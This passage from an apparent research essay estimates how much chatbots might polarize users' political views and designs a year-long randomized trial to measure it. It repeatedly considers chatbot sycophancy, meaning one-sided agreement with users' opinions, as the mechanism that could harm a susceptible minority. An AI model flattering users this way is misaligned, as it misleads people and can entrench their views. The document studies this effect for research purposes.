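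The predicted effect on affective polarization is the least well supported. No experiment has compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot on this outcome. Kim and colleagues found differences of 3.1 and 5.3 points between partisan chatbots, or 0.10 and 0.18 SD, given an SD of about 30 points in their sample. The prediction assumes that an ordinary chatbot differs from no chatbot by at most 0.10 SD. On Kim and colleagues' scale, where the average score was 47, the predicted effect is less than one point in either direction.

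### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the pessimistic estimate for extremity, an effect of 0.06 SD per conversation, and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Values | Effect on extremity after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% of use is political; 27% of the effect remains | 0.02 SD |
| Political share of use | 0.5% to 3.9% | 0.004 to 0.03 SD |
| Degree of sycophancy | From Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot to one that gives only supporting arguments | −0.03 to 0.04 SD |
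| Persistence | From gone within a month to never fading | 0.003 to 0.07 SD |

Sycophancy and persistence matter about equally, and both matter more than the political share of use. Only sycophancy changes the direction of the effect. The figure for a completely one-sided chatbot is rough because it is half the 0.22 SD gap estimated earlier by extending Conlon and Schwardmann's trend line.

Almost all the evidence on persistence comes from studies of chatbots that tried to change people's minds, and how much an effect fades may depend on what the chatbot argued. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), chatbots moved people toward either rule-based or consequence-based moral judgments. Two weeks later, the shift toward rule-based judgments had partly faded, while the shift toward consequence-based judgments had not changed significantly. Each group had only about 60 people,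 so this difference may be due to chance.

The average effect stays below 0.1 SD when any one input is set to its worst value, and reaches about 0.22 SD when all three are. That combination is unlikely today, but a future chatbot that was much more one-sided and kept reminding users of their opinions could make the prediction badly wrong.

### How an average can hide a harmed minority

Political use is probably concentrated among certain people. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots to get election information in October 2026, about one in six chatbot users. If those people had all the political conversations, each would have about 74 a year. The same pessimistic calculation then gives an effect of 0.12 SD for them and none for everyone else, while the average stays at 0.02 SD.

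The harm could fall on even fewer users. In the earlier example, an effect of 0.3 SD on 5% of users raised the average by 0.015 SD. That is below 0.019 SD, the smallest effect on affective polarization that Nyhan and colleagues could detect on Facebook. A chatbot study with the same precision would probably report a null result.

*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, which is about 132 million of roughly 270 million people. A hypothetical 5% of those users would be 6.6 million people, or about 3.2 million if only daily users were at risk. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users worldwide by February 2026, and 5% of them would be 45 million. These figures show only how many affected people a null result could miss.

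Recruiting a larger general sample is an inefficient way to find such a group. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.015 SD, a simple comparison needs about

2 × (2.8 / 0.015)² ≈ 70,000

people in each group. If researchers could identify the susceptible 5% beforehand, the same formula with 0.3 SD gives about 175. They can't identify them exactly, but they could recruit many more people who already discuss politics with chatbots, feel attached to them or treat them as authorities.

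### Four common errors

Comparing a flattering chatbot only with a hostile or critical one can't show the effect of chatbots, because no group went without a chatbot. Using the 0.18 SD difference between Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots in the formula here, instead of comparing each with no chat, would be a milder version of the same mistake. The formula would then wrongly predict a gap 0.06 SD wider after a year.

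People also mistakenly treat experiments that remove something as proof that it was harmless. A sample of long-time users who gave up a platform, or part of a feed, for a few weeks is a warning sign of this mistake. Nyhan and colleagues called for longer experiments or experiments with new users. They found no evidence that their results varied with how long people had been on Facebook, which is mildly reassuring but does not replace those experiments.

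Another error is to call an increase in certainty "polarization". This would turn the prediction above into a claim that chatbots are driving Americans apart, when the only expected increase is in how sure Americans are of their positions. Readers can catch the error by checking the survey question, which will be about how sure people are, not what they want or whom they dislike.

The last error is to multiply the effect of one session by the number of sessions. It usually produces a large long-term figure that no follow-up measurement supports. If each of 12 conversations on a single issue raised certainty by 0.13 SD and none of the effect faded, the total would be 1.6 SD. Counting all 520 conversations gives 68 SD, which is absurd. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, certainty stayed flat or fell slightly from session to session.

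### A study that could settle the question

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is the closest existing model for this study, but it lasted only three weeks and covered personal problems. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset of 770 Italian adults who talked with AI in four waves, and notes that most studies measure attitudes right after a single exposure. Comparing two halves of a sample that size would reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 SD or larger, and the effects predicted here are far smaller.

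A decisive study would recruit people who don't yet use chatbots and randomly assign them to one of four conditions for a year:

- no chatbot, with access promised at the end
- a chatbot that gives arguments on both sides equally
- an ordinary chatbot
- a more sycophantic chatbot

Researchers would compare the no-chat group with the chatbot groups to measure the effect of access, and compare the three chatbots with one another to measure the effect of agreement. They would survey everyone every few months and record what share of the chatbot's political arguments supported the user. After the year, they could withdraw the chatbot from a random half of its users and follow them for several more months. That would show how long the effects last and whether removing the chatbot reverses them.

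Researchers should assign whole groups of acquaintances to the same condition, because friends talk politics with one another. In some other groups, only half of the members would get a chatbot. Any difference between the other half and people in groups with no chatbots would be spillover. This design would still miss effects that pass through politicians and publishers.

Before collecting data, the researchers would commit to measuring extremity, certainty and affective polarization separately, and would state which kinds of people they expect to be most susceptible. They would also choose the smallest effect that matters. A reasonable choice is 0.05 SD in a year, which is more than twice the average yearly growth in affective polarization in the US since 1978.

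To rule out 0.05 SD convincingly, the study should be able to detect about 0.03 SD. If earlier answers account for three-quarters of the variation among people, each condition needs

2 × (2.8 / 0.03)² × 0.25 ≈ 4,400

people. Friends tend to change together, so each adds a little less information than a stranger would. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.05 between members, the number rises by 20%. Some people also drop out. Kim and colleagues lost 18% of their participants before a follow-up at least four weeks later, and a year would probably cost more. Even at 18%, each condition needs about 6,400 people, or about 26,000 in all, slightly more than the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources.

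### What each side should accept as evidence

The study would support the view that chatbots polarize their users if the ordinary chatbot raised extremity or affective polarization by at least 0.05 SD compared with no chatbot, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The evidence would be stronger if the effect grew over the year and was larger with the more sycophantic chatbot. A harmful effect in the susceptible group alone would also support this view if the researchers had named that group in advance.

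Skeptics would be right if the intervals for both outcomes lay entirely between −0.05 and 0.05 SD and the interval for the susceptible group were reasonably narrow. The second condition is needed because the average effect could be near zero even if a minority were harmed.

Two other results are quite likely. Certainty might rise while the other outcomes stay the same, and researchers should then check whether the beliefs people became surer of are true. Or only the more sycophantic chatbot might polarize people, which would mean current chatbots are fairly safe in this respect but could become harmful if developers made them more agreeable.

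### Practical and ethical limits

New users are becoming hard to find. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, about seven in ten nonusers said they were unlikely to start within a year, and only 21% said they were at least somewhat likely to. That 21% is still about 29 million people, but they may differ from earlier adopters. Nonusers are older on average, and six in ten say lack of interest is a major reason for not using chatbots. People who use a chatbot mainly because researchers pay them may use it differently from enthusiasts.

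Keeping the control group away from AI would be just as difficult. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries above search results, and some people would start using chatbots at work. If one in five people in the control group began using a chatbot and one in five in the chatbot groups stopped, the measured difference would shrink to 60% of the full effect. The study would then need almost three times as many people to detect it.

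Unlike the Facebook experiment, this study would deliberately give some people more agreement, which raises ethical concerns. Researchers could limit the risk by making the sycophantic chatbot no more one-sided than the most agreeable chatbots on the market, though they would learn less about the effects of more sycophantic ones. They could also exclude people in a mental health crisis and adopt a stopping rule like Nyhan and colleagues', which would have ended the intervention early if it had affected participants' welfare much more than expected. Participants would need to know that chatbots can differ in style and that researchers will analyze their conversations, which may make some less willing to discuss politics.

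Developers would probably replace the chatbot's underlying model before the year was over. If researchers kept the old version, they would know exactly what they had tested, but few people might still be using it when the results came out. Letting the chatbot update would be more realistic, but it would make it harder to tell which version had caused a change.
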